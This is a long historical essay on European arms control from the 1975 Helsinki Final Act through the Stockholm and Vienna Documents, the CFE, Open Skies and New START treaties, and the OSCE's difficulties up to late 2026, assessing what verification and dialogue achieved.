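The preparatory talks ended in June 1973 with a rulebook, the CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973). Under its consensus rule, a decision passed unless a representative raised an objection and described it as an obstacle to that decision. States also took part "outside military alliances", so Malta had the same formal standing as the Soviet Union. A government could join without fearing that a majority would overrule it, but any government could block a decision. Malta withheld consensus for weeks in the summer of 1983 because it wanted a conference on Mediterranean security, delaying the end of a meeting that had already lasted almost three years.

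Delegates sorted the agenda into three "baskets". The first covered security, including ten principles of conduct and the military measures. The second covered trade, science and the environment, and the third covered family visits, information, culture and education. A government could withhold agreement on one basket until it won concessions in another. The ten principles covered both frontiers and human rights, so a state that wanted to discuss frontiers could not easily confine human rights to the third basket.

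The Final Act created no permanent body and scheduled only one follow-up meeting, at Belgrade in 1977, which would decide on any others. Eastern governments had wanted a permanent organisation, but became less keen as they realised what else it might discuss. The follow-up meetings gave critics dates on which governments would have to answer for their record.

### Voluntary notice and how states used it

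Under the Final Act, a state would notify all the others of any manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days before it began. The notice would include the manoeuvre's purpose, area and expected dates, and the type and number of forces. For a country extending beyond Europe, such as the Soviet Union, this applied only to manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontier with another European participant, which left out most of European Russia. Inviting observers was voluntary, and the host would decide how many came and under what conditions. The Act left notification of troop movements, as distinct from manoeuvres, to each state's discretion, and it did not provide for inspections.

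Compliance under these terms was already hard to judge in the first months. In October 1975 a British minister told the House of Lords that the Warsaw Pact had notified none of its manoeuvres since the signing, but that, as far as the government knew, none had exceeded 25,000 troops (Hansard, 1975). NATO acknowledged in an assessment that year that it was difficult to estimate their size reliably. Western governments therefore could not be sure whether the Pact was breaking the understanding or had nothing to report.

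According to an American assessment from about early 1977, published by Unredacted (2014), a blog of the National Security Archive in Washington, the Soviet military had apparently lost its place in the negotiations on these measures at the last minute. It then stalled for six months until it reached a compromise with the foreign ministry, and afterwards it ran the notifications itself. The Soviet Union had by then given notice of two exercises, both of which could have involved well under 25,000 troops. The State Department suspected that Moscow was trying to earn credit to use at the Belgrade meeting.

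By March 1978 NATO had announced seven manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, the Warsaw Pact six and the non-aligned states one, according to figures the British defence secretary gave Parliament (Hansard, 1978). NATO had notified its large exercises sooner, however. By January 1976 it had already given notice of seven exercises, including every one above that threshold, a minister reported (Hansard, 1976).

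Western officials also looked for loopholes. Soon after the signing, American political advisers discussed whether to call Reforger, the exercise in which the United States flew reinforcements to Europe, a "military movement" rather than a manoeuvre, because states did not have to give notice of movements. The declassified cables, which Unredacted describes, show that the officials wanted to avoid giving notice, but not how often they succeeded.

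In November 1983, after an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers under radio silence, NATO held Able Archer, a rehearsal of procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Parts of the Soviet military feared a real attack, although historians disagree about how seriously. *Unredacted* argues that advance notice would have greatly reduced the danger, but its author had not seen the American cables from 1983. A government could also have complied fully with the Final Act without giving notice of either event, because Able Archer was a command-post exercise without 25,000 troops in the field and the airlift was a movement of troops, not an exercise.

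Moscow also took advantage of the weak terms. In September 1981, while the Solidarity movement was challenging Poland's communist government, the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise near the Polish border without stating how many troops would take part. The Reagan administration later told Congress that this broke a political commitment, but the United States had no right to send anyone to count the troops. Notices still continued through the worst years of the early 1980s. In 1984 the Warsaw Pact gave notice of an exercise of 60,000 troops held partly in East Germany, according to Hansard (1987).

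### From Belgrade to Madrid

At the Belgrade meeting of 1977–78, the American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, raised the cases of individual Soviet dissidents, and the Soviet delegates objected to interference in their internal affairs. The closing document contained no new measures, but the delegates agreed to meet again in Madrid in 1980.

France had meanwhile proposed a European disarmament conference with confidence-building measures as its first phase, according to a NATO paper of the period. This gave the two sides something to trade at Madrid. The Soviet Union wanted a conference on military security that would attract public attention, while Western governments wanted stronger language on human rights and measures that covered Soviet territory as far as the Urals. The Madrid talks began in November 1980, with Soviet troops in Afghanistan, and broke off for much of 1982 after Poland's government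 imposed martial law. They finished in September 1983, days after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

The delegates agreed to hold a special conference in Stockholm and gave it an unusually exact mandate. It had to produce CSBMs, the stricter and verifiable form of confidence-building measure, that covered the whole of Europe. The Soviet Union accepted this mandate eighteen months before Gorbachev came to power, so he cannot be credited with all of the progress. But the mandate called only for "adequate forms of verification", and Moscow had not yet said which forms it would accept.

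### The Stockholm Document of 1986

The Stockholm conference opened on 17 January 1984. A week later NATO proposed six measures, including 45 days' notice of exercises, observers at every notified activity and on-site inspection. The Soviets preferred declarations, and for the first eighteen months the delegates argued about which kind of agreement to write. Practical drafting began at the end of 1985, around the time Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva. The decisive change came in August 1986, when the chief Soviet delegate, Oleg Grinevsky, publicly accepted inspection of troop movements, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* reported. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, then came to Stockholm to confirm the concession.

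The remaining bargaining took about a month. NATO settled for a higher notification threshold than it wanted, and the United States agreed to announce troop movements by air from America to Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The negotiators dropped NATO's proposed exchange of information about where each army was based. On 19 September, the day their mandate expired, the delegates stopped the conference clock, and they finished on 22 September.

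The table compares the Final Act with the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding |
| Threshold for notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if organised as a division or at least two brigades; 3,000 for landings and parachute drops |
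| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of the frontier | All of it west of the Urals |
| Troop transfers | Notice at the state's discretion | Notice of transfers into the zone, or to assembly points within it, at the same threshold |
| Observers | Invited if the host wishes | Two from every state that accepts, at 17,000 troops (5,000 for landings and drops) |
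| Annual calendar | None | Due by 15 November for the following year |
| Very large exercises | No restriction | Over 40,000 troops: barred unless in the calendar. Over 75,000: barred unless forecast two years ahead |
| Inspection | None | On the ground, from the air or both, with no right of refusal |

The 1986 terms, agreed eleven years after the first set, also closed the loophole that American officials had found in the 1970s, because an airlift of 19,000 soldiers for a large exercise would now have required notice.

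A state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and request an inspection. The other state had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36. It could dispute the reasons for the inspection but could not delay it on those grounds. Up to four inspectors could spend 48 hours in the area with their own maps, cameras and binoculars. Restricted sites, permanent installations, ships and the insides of vehicles were off limits. These limits partly addressed the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, in which inspectors learn too much, while still letting inspectors see whether two divisions were camped in a field.

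No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Warsaw Pact members could in principle have used up one another's quotas with friendly inspections. The chairman therefore recorded an understanding that states would not use their alliances to get around the system.

The Stockholm Document still did not limit forces. A government could hold an exercise of any size if it gave enough notice. The long notice made it harder to disguise a sudden build-up as training, and *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said this reduced a "remote but still significant" risk of surprise attack. The article called the document the first arms control agreement since the superpowers signed the SALT II treaty on strategic weapons in 1979.

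### The first inspections

At least a dozen Western observers attended the first exercise under the new rules, held in western Czechoslovakia in early 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1st War Games Observed Under East-West Pact* (1987). Warsaw Pact states had given notice of 31 more exercises for that year, 18 of them in the Soviet Union.

Later in 1987 the United States requested the first inspection on Soviet soil. Moscow had announced an exercise of 15,000 troops near Minsk, which the 1975 terms would not have required it to do. The announced number was 2,000 below the threshold for observers, but American intelligence suspected it was higher because parts of a tank division and a motorised rifle division were involved. The Soviet authorities agreed almost at once, and four American officers spent two days touring about 20 square miles by jeep and helicopter. They could not enter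 headquarters or command posts, but they were satisfied that the exercise was no bigger than announced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987). The Soviet Union then inspected an exercise in Turkey.

Inspections soon became more varied. In March 1988 Soviet inspectors asked to see a NATO winter exercise of 14,000 troops in Norway at 36 hours' notice, according to the Los Angeles Times column *The World* (1988). In May 1989 four Soviet inspectors visited an area of central Italy where nobody had reported any military activity (*The World*, 1989). Such visits matter because they test whether states are notifying all their exercises, while a visit to a notified exercise can only test whether the notice is accurate.

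A West German officer said after the first year that NATO had learned little new about Eastern forces. He thought it mattered more that everyone had carried out the terms without arguments. NATO staff expected this conduct to influence the nuclear negotiations, where inspection was a much more serious matter. In December 1987, the Soviet Union accepted far more intrusive inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (1988), Soviet and American negotiators on strategic weapons no longer disputed the principle of inspection by early 1988 and were working out the methods. SIPRI attributes that breakthrough to the missile treaty, although the Stockholm agreement came first.

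### Fifteen years of troop talks without a treaty

The other forum in Kissinger's trade, the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks, did much worse. The talks opened in Vienna in October 1973 and closed in February 1989 without an agreement. Only members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact took part. Unlike the CSCE, the talks aimed directly at verified limits, covering forces in the two Germanys, the Low Countries, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

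The talks stalled over how many soldiers there were. NATO wanted each alliance to reduce its ground troops to about 700,000. It believed the East had more and would therefore have to withdraw more. The East first proposed roughly matching cuts, which would have preserved any advantage it had. NATO compiled its own figures for both sides (NATO working paper, 1975). The Warsaw Pact's numbers, presented in 1976, were roughly 150,000 lower than the Western estimate.

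By 1978 the East had accepted equal ceilings in principle, but this made the disagreement over how many soldiers it had harder to avoid. By the Eastern count the two alliances were already nearly level, while by NATO's the East had to withdraw about 150,000 more soldiers. The two sides also disagreed about the inspections that might have settled the matter. In December 1985 NATO offered to stop insisting on agreed figures and start with small American and Soviet withdrawals, checked by about 30 inspections a year. Moscow, where Gorbachev had been in power for nine months, would not accept the inspections. Eight months later, his delegates at the Stockholm talks agreed to inspections.

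Both sides then began to look beyond MBFR. In June 1986 the Warsaw Pact proposed cutting conventional forces in Europe by 25%. The Americans did not respond, as Akhromeev complained to them in a conversation published by the National Security Archive (2019). New talks covering the whole of Europe opened in March 1989 and led in less than two years to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe of November 1990. The Soviet government had already changed its policy before these talks began. Gorbachev had announced large unilateral withdrawals, and the Warsaw Pact had published new figures for its forces.

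Some governments had found the unsuccessful talks useful. In 1971 Senator Mike Mansfield tried to halve the number of American troops in Europe, and the Nixon administration argued against giving away cuts that negotiators might later trade. Brezhnev's offer of talks in May 1971 helped defeat Mansfield's proposal. The MBFR talks therefore probably delayed unilateral American reductions. But there is little sign that a verified treaty was within reach before 1985, so it is hard to argue that dialogue displaced one in this case.

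The comparison also weakens two simple accounts of Helsinki. If regular meetings built enough trust to produce verified limits, fifteen years in Vienna should have done so. If a new Soviet leader was enough by himself, MBFR should have succeeded after 1985 as Stockholm did. However, Stockholm required armies to show what they were doing, while MBFR required them to agree on a starting count and then send soldiers home.

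### Did Helsinki change Soviet policy?

Institutions with ties to the Helsinki process or to Western defence rate its effects highly. The president of the National Defense University, an American military college, wrote that history would count the process among the most successful campaigns of the Cold War. Dodis, which publishes Swiss diplomatic documents, said in 2026 that the process contributed significantly to the Cold War's peaceful end. However, Dodis was announcing a conference in the official programme of Switzerland's OSCE chairmanship, so it had little reason to express doubts.

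Daniel Thomas, in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), and Sarah Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011), make the most detailed case. In their account, the human rights clauses mattered more than the military ones. Citizens in the East formed groups to monitor whether their governments kept their promises, starting with the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1976 and Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia. These groups passed evidence to Western activists and politicians, who raised it at the follow-up meetings, until better relations with the West depended partly on how Moscow treated its own people.

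Soviet leaders do not seem to have expected this. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that several members of the Politburo worried about the human rights clauses in 1975. The foreign minister, Gromyko, thought the clauses were what the formal models call cheap talk, and he reassured them that the Soviet government would remain master in its own house.

For ten years he appeared to be right. The authorities arrested the Moscow group's founder, Yuri Orlov, in 1977, and its last free members disbanded it in 1982. *Giving Real Life to Helsinki Accords* (1986), written by activists from East and West, said that Europe had considerably less security and cooperation than in 1975. Because these activists had good reason to believe in the process, their verdict makes it difficult to argue that the network had already changed Soviet policy by the summer when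 Moscow accepted inspections.

Snyder's better evidence comes from the next follow-up meeting, in Vienna from 1986 to 1989. The Soviet Union wanted to host a human rights conference in Moscow, and under the consensus rule it needed everyone's agreement. The United States and Britain held out while the Soviet authorities released political prisoners, stopped jamming Western radio stations and let more people emigrate. The two governments agreed to the conference in January 1989. The forum had given Western governments something specific to withhold, but the bargain worked because Gorbachev wanted the conference, and Brezhnev would probably not have asked for it.

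The timing supports those who credit Gorbachev, among them Archie Brown in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996). NATO proposed inspections in January 1984. Andropov's and Chernenko's governments rejected the proposal, and Gorbachev's accepted it after seventeen months in office. Grinevsky later recalled that the general staff had resisted and that Gorbachev had settled the argument in the Politburo. This is a negotiator's recollection rather than a record of the meeting, but it fits the American assessment of 1977, which also described the military as controlling how far the measures went.

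Even if Gorbachev deserves the credit, dialogue may have shaped his ideas. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum on conversations with a visiting group of prominent Americans, including Kissinger. According to the National Security Archive, the memorandum contains the most powerful argument for separating a treaty on intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over missile defence. Three days later, Gorbachev publicly offered to separate them. This is unusually direct evidence that conversations with Americans influenced a Soviet decision, though they took place during a private visit to Moscow and had no connection with the CSCE.

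Economic decline is a third explanation. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth (2000) argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that slow growth and a heavy military burden pushed Soviet leaders towards retrenchment. This helps to explain the troop withdrawals announced in 1988. It explains the Soviet acceptance of inspections at Stockholm less well, because admitting four inspectors to a field near Minsk saved no money, and Moscow had continued to refuse inspections while the economy slowed from the 1970s.

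The border recognition that Moscow gained in 1975 probably explains why the Soviet Union signed the Final Act and kept attending meetings at which other governments criticised it. Walking out would have devalued the document it regarded as its prize. Some accounts also credit recognition with making the Soviet Union secure enough to relax, but there is little evidence of this in the following decade, when Moscow deployed new missiles in Europe and invaded Afghanistan. West Germany had also already accepted the existing frontiers in treaties of 1970.

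The Final Act recognized each state's right to join an alliance or stay out of one, a principle that later worked against the settlement Moscow had wanted to protect. In Washington in May 1990, President Bush asked Gorbachev whether this right applied to a united Germany, and Gorbachev agreed that it did. Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who both worked for Bush at the time, describe the visible dismay of Gorbachev's delegation in *Germany Unified and Europe Transformed* (1995). The concession was easier for Gorbachev to defend because his country had signed the Final Act, but the Act did not cause unification within NATO, since East Germany was already collapsing.

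On the military side, the evidence best supports the view that the forum enabled a change that came mainly from Moscow. When Gorbachev decided to accept inspections, the delegates in Stockholm already had a mandate, a set of proposals and working groups, and they needed only a month to finish. He would probably have accepted inspections in some other agreement anyway, as he did in the missile treaty fifteen months later. But that treaty gave inspection rights only to the two superpowers, while the CSCE also gave Switzerland and Yugoslavia the right to send inspectors into the Soviet Union.

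## European measures under strain since 1990

After accepting inspectors at Stockholm, Soviet leaders soon agreed to much broader measures. In November 1990 the CSCE states adopted the Vienna Document, a larger set of CSBMs. Two days later the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which set legal limits on tanks, guns and aircraft. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let states photograph one another's territory from the air. In *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, von Arx (2012) still credited the three agreements with creating a "culture of openness and transparency".

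Russia has since left both treaties. It still nominally belongs to the Vienna Document, the least demanding of the three. These agreements, and some looser promises from the same years, differ in how well they could be verified, so their record since relations worsened is a rough test of what verification adds.

### Promises without inspectors

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. Both governments then withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or inspections. The United States later complained that Russia had not finished scrapping the warheads of its ground forces, but had no right to inspect them.

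The Budapest Memorandum of 1994 fared far worse. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and to consult if questions arose about the promise. Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, when Russian troops were already in Crimea. The meeting was held in Paris, but the Russian foreign minister did not attend, although he was in the city that day.

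The government in Moscow had its own reason to keep the 1991 promises, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and the warheads were safer in fewer places. By 2014 the Russian government considered taking Crimea more important than keeping its commitments.

### How the Vienna Document works

The Vienna Document builds on the Stockholm Document. Like its predecessor, it is politically binding, and it applies to 57 states. Its main addition is a yearly exchange of data about armies in peacetime, whether or not they are holding exercises. The table lists the main terms of the 2011 edition and is based largely on *The Vienna Document* (2023), a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group.

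| Measure | When it applies | What other states get |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | Every year, by 15 December | Units, manpower, major weapons and plans to deploy new ones |
| Notice of exercises | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns | 42 days' warning |
| Observers | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns; 3,500 troops for landings and parachute drops | An invitation to watch |
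| Inspection | Up to three a year in each country | A look at an area the inspectors choose |
| Evaluation visit | One to 15 a year, depending on the number of units | A check of a unit against the data its government supplied |
| Query | Any unusual military activity that worries another state | An explanation within 48 hours |

A state that is not satisfied with the explanation it asked for can call a meeting with the other government, and then a meeting of all 57 states. The second meeting can only make recommendations.

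Three inspections a year is few for an area as large as European Russia. The document also applies mainly to ground forces. It covers ships and aircraft only when they support a land exercise or put troops ashore, so it did not cover most activity by Russia's Black Sea Fleet, based in Crimea.

### Snap exercises and divided ones

A state does not have to give 42 days' notice of an exercise that begins without warning to the troops involved. It has to announce the exercise only when it starts, and to invite observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. The exemption has a legitimate purpose, since an army learns little about its readiness if its units know the date six weeks ahead. But on 26 February 2014 President Putin ordered a snap check of 150,000 troops in western and central Russia, and early the next morning Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea's parliament. The check put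 a large army within reach of Ukraine just as the government in Kyiv had to decide whether to fight.

A government can disclose more than it has to. *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, describes a voluntary notice of the aims, dates and size of a snap exercise.

Governments can also stay below the thresholds by reporting a large exercise as several small ones, because the thresholds apply to troops in one activity under a single operational command. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that would have obliged them to invite observers from every state. Germany's defence minister put the total at more than 100,000. Part of the difference depended on whether one counted the other exercises Russia was holding at the same time, some as far away as the Arctic.

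A new edition could have closed both gaps, much as Stockholm closed gaps in the Final Act. Russia proposed several times before 2014 that the document be updated. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended the CFE Treaty. Later in the decade NATO members became willing to update the document, but by then Russia refused to discuss it until NATO stopped trying to contain Russia.

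### What Russia answered and what it refused

Ukraine used the query procedure in 2014, as Russian troops gathered on its border. The American mission to the OSCE later said that Russia gave no detailed information and refused to attend the meetings, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request* (2022). Ukraine also invited other governments to send observers. In March 2014, 30 states sent 56 unarmed officers and officials, but armed men repeatedly turned them back at the edge of Crimea and once fired warning shots. The following month, separatists in the eastern town of Sloviansk captured a German-led inspection team and held most of its members for eight days. Inspectors' rights under the document applied only to governments, and Moscow denied responsibility for the gunmen.

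In April 2021 Russian troops gathered near Ukraine again, and Ukraine sent another query. Russia replied that it was conducting no significant military activity that it had to report, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE*. Most of the troops returned to their bases that spring but left much of their equipment behind.

Ukraine tried again on 11 February 2022. Two days later its foreign minister announced that Russia had not responded, Ukrinform reported in *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*. Russia said it sent a formal reply on 14 February, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*, so both accounts may be correct if the reply was late. In the reply, Russia again said that there was no significant activity to report. A Russian statement on the website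 Embassylife called the query an attempt to distract attention from Ukraine's own forces near the separatist regions.

The last stage of the procedure was a joint meeting on 18 February, six days before Russia invaded Ukraine. It was open to all the participating states and lasted two hours and ten minutes, according to the OSCE's official journal (2022). Russia objected in advance to any decision and stayed away, TASS reported. The American ambassador told the meeting that Russia probably had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, compared with about 100,000 on 30 January, according to the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022).

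Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia had meanwhile asked about a joint Russian-Belarusian exercise in Belarus. Belarus was more cooperative than Russia, and Lithuania said in a statement published by the OSCE (2022) that it valued Belarus's willingness to engage in dialogue. On 24 February 2022, Russian columns drove into Ukraine from Belarus. Belarusian officials may not have known what Russia was planning, in which case even honest answers from them would have been falsely reassuring.

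The procedure did produce some information. Russia put a denial on record, and governments without large intelligence services heard the American troop estimate in a setting where Russia could have challenged it. But the estimate came from American intelligence, not Russian disclosures. Russia's refusal to explain was also a poor warning sign, because Russia gave practically the same answer before the partial withdrawal in 2021 and the invasion in 2022.

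Inspections might have told other states more, but Covid-19 gave governments a reason to refuse them. In January 2022 Russia cited the pandemic when it refused a Latvian inspection. A month earlier, Hamilton (2021) reported in *U.S. hosts Russia for a Vienna Document 2011 specified area inspection*, the US Army had received Russian inspectors in Bavaria for two days. The Americans flew them over two large training areas and a barracks, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. So during the build-up Russia could still check what American troops in Germany were doing, while Latvia, a neighbour with good reason to worry, could not check on Russian troops.

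In January 2023 Russia announced that it would not supply its data for that year, according to the Armenian news site Mamul.am. Other states kept exchanging theirs.

### Limits that inspectors could count

The CFE Treaty allowed each of the two blocs 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 heavy guns, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, according to the Kyiv Post. It avoided the dispute over numbers that had defeated the troop talks in Vienna, both because tanks are easier to count than soldiers and because each state declared its own equipment and let the others check it. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that inspection quotas were larger for the first 120 days so that states could check these declarations.

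Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It then claimed that three army divisions were exempt because they now belonged to the navy. Other governments noticed and delayed ratification. In June 1991 Moscow agreed to count the divisions' equipment toward the limits and promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals.

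The reductions went faster than the treaty required. When the last of three phases began in November 1994, the parties had eliminated about 35,000 weapons, more than 70% of the total, compared with the 60% scheduled. The number eventually passed 72,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*. States also carried out more than 4,000 inspections, according to a count from some years ago in the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. No forum or data exchange in Europe has a comparable record.

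The treaty was probably not responsible for all of these cuts. Russia could not have afforded to keep the Soviet army, and most countries' forces fell well below their treaty limits. But the inspections let neighbours see the cuts, and tanks destroyed in front of inspectors could not return to service in a crisis.

When Russia broke the treaty's rules, the other parties knew by how much. Russia kept more equipment on its southern and northern flanks than the treaty permitted, partly because of the war in Chechnya. The other parties raised the flank limits in 1996, and Russia exceeded the new limits too, though it stayed within its overall limits.

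The treaty ended because the parties disagreed about its terms. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, so limits for two blocs soon made little sense, and in 1999 the parties signed an adapted version with national ceilings. NATO members would not ratify it until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Russia complained that the treaty did not limit forces in the Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004. In 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty, including inspections, data exchanges and force ceilings, as another Arms Control Association report describes.

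Russia formally withdrew from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on 7 November 2023, and NATO members suspended their own participation in response. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, regards this as the effective end of the post-Cold War system of conventional arms control. For the invasion of Ukraine, however, Russia's suspension of the treaty in 2007 was more important. Russia went to war with Georgia eight months after the suspension took effect, and by 2022 its forces had been free of the treaty's limits for fourteen years.

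### The end of the Open Skies flights

The Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002, gave each member a quota of unarmed observation flights over the others at 72 hours' notice. Officers from the observed country flew on the aircraft, and every member could obtain copies of the photographs. The United States and Russia had better pictures from their satellites, but most of the 30 or so other members did not. By 2020 the parties had made more than 1,500 flights.

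The Open Skies Treaty broke down through a series of retaliations. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and near Georgia's breakaway regions. The United States responded by restricting flights over Alaska and Hawaii, and in November 2020 it withdrew. Russia followed in December 2021, while it was massing troops near Ukraine. The United States still tracked the build-up by satellite, so the loss mattered most to smaller countries, which now had to rely on American accounts of it. Some doubted those accounts because of the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

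### New START and what followed it

Nuclear treaties also came under strain. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles remained in force after its inspections ended, as planned, in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. No inspection system remained to settle the dispute, and the treaty ended in 2019.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It provided for 18 inspections a year and a data exchange every six months, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*. The system kept working during the Crimea crisis, and the two countries made more than 300 inspections in all. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin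 suspended Russia's participation, saying it could not admit American inspectors to nuclear sites while the West was helping Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

Russia promised to keep to New START's limits after it suspended the treaty. American officials reported in early 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Inspections could have made them more certain, because satellite images show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries.

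New START expired on 5 February 2026 because it could be extended only once, and the United States and Russia had already done so in 2021. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits it and earlier bilateral treaties with dramatic cuts in both countries' stockpiles. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump called the idea good, but his government never accepted it, according to a news agency report relayed in Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026). Accepting the offer would have kept the limits in place but not necessarily restored inspections.

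On the day the treaty expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contact, suspended since 2021. The next day the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for arms talks as soon as possible. American officials met Russians in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet Chinese officials the day after. By August, however, there was no dialogue between Moscow and Washington on arms control, according to a source cited in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

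On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association was unimpressed in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), because the five recognised nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. By December there were still no negotiations on limits.

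The Shenzhen dialogue probably did not displace a verified treaty, because Washington wanted China to accept limits, which China refused to do, and Russia wanted to count the French and British arsenals. A stronger complaint is that the leaders could announce a dialogue and avoid explaining why they had let the last limits lapse.

Verification did not preserve any of these treaties, since a government can withdraw from even the best-inspected agreement, but it did change how they failed. Russia publicly rejected the CFE Treaty and New START, and other governments knew which information they had lost. Under the Vienna Document, Russia could remain a participant while giving uninformative answers. Its suspension of the CFE Treaty still gave little useful warning of war because it came so long before the invasion of Ukraine.

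### The OSCE during the war

The CSCE became the OSCE in 1995 and kept its consensus rule. On 21 March 2014, three days after Russia announced the annexation of Crimea, all the participating states, including Russia, agreed to send civilian monitors to Ukraine. The first monitors arrived within about a day. The mission eventually had more than a thousand staff, and in 2017 it recorded over 400,000 ceasefire violations. Armed groups often turned its patrols back. Its reports did not stop the fighting, but they gave outsiders an account independent of both armies. The mission ended in March 2022 because Russia would not renew it. A separatist court later sentenced two of the mission's Ukrainian employees to 13 years in prison.

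States other than Russia have also blocked decisions. After 2021 the participating states failed for five years to agree on a regular OSCE budget, and the organisation ran on monthly funds frozen at the 2021 level. Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026), from a Vienna news site, attributes this both to the war and to demands for spending cuts, notably from the United States. In December 2025 the United States threatened to reconsider its participation unless the OSCE reformed, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Ministerial Council in Vienna* (2025). The states adopted a budget in March 2026 that was about 10% below the 2021 figure and eliminated more than a hundred jobs. In November 2026 they agreed on a budget of €123 million for 2027.

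The OSCE's participating states could not agree on who should chair it after Switzerland. Russia had already blocked Estonia from chairing it in 2024. TASS's *OSCE Ministerial meeting to be held in Switzerland’s Lugano* (2026) cites a Russian diplomat as saying that Türkiye was blocking Cyprus for 2027. Switzerland proposed a package of six countries for the coming years. At the annual meeting of ministers in Lugano on 3 December 2026, the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said there was still no consensus and that an OSCE without a chair would be paralysed, according to Report's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026). The American and Russian foreign ministers did not attend.

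Supporters of the OSCE point out that it is one of the last forums where Russia and Western states still meet, as Deutschlandfunk's *OSZE-Konferenz in Lugano begonnen* (2026) observes. Talks there have achieved little during the war. Elbalad News' *سويسرا* (2026) reports Cassis's admission that Switzerland's attempts to open channels between the warring sides in Vienna had only partly succeeded, because there was little willingness to hold a real dialogue. The better argument is that the OSCE could help to guarantee a future ceasefire, a role diplomats expect it could play, according to The Straits Times' *OSCE meets in Switzerland with future clouded by Ukraine war deadlock* (2026). In 2014 it put monitors on the ground far sooner than a new organisation could have done.

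Critics reply that a seat in the organisation gives Russia legitimacy. In 2023 the foreign ministers of Ukraine and the three Baltic states boycotted the annual meeting because Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was coming. The Baltic ministers said his presence risked making an aggressor look like a legitimate member of the community. Russia also keeps its veto. In 1992 the member states adopted a rule that lets them act against a gross violator without its consent, and they used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia. But the rule overrides only the violator's own objection, so Belarus could still block action against Russia.

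Membership has given Russia little protection, however. Western governments imposed heavy sanctions on it while continuing to meet with it in Vienna. In March 2022, 45 states sent experts to investigate the war under an OSCE human rights procedure that does not require consensus. The experts reported clear patterns of violations of the laws of war by Russian forces. Ukraine has also stayed in the organisation, although it has more reason to leave than any other member. The OSCE costs little to maintain, but any new monitoring mission would again need Russia's consent, and Russia could end it in the same way.

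## Attempts to copy Helsinki in other regions

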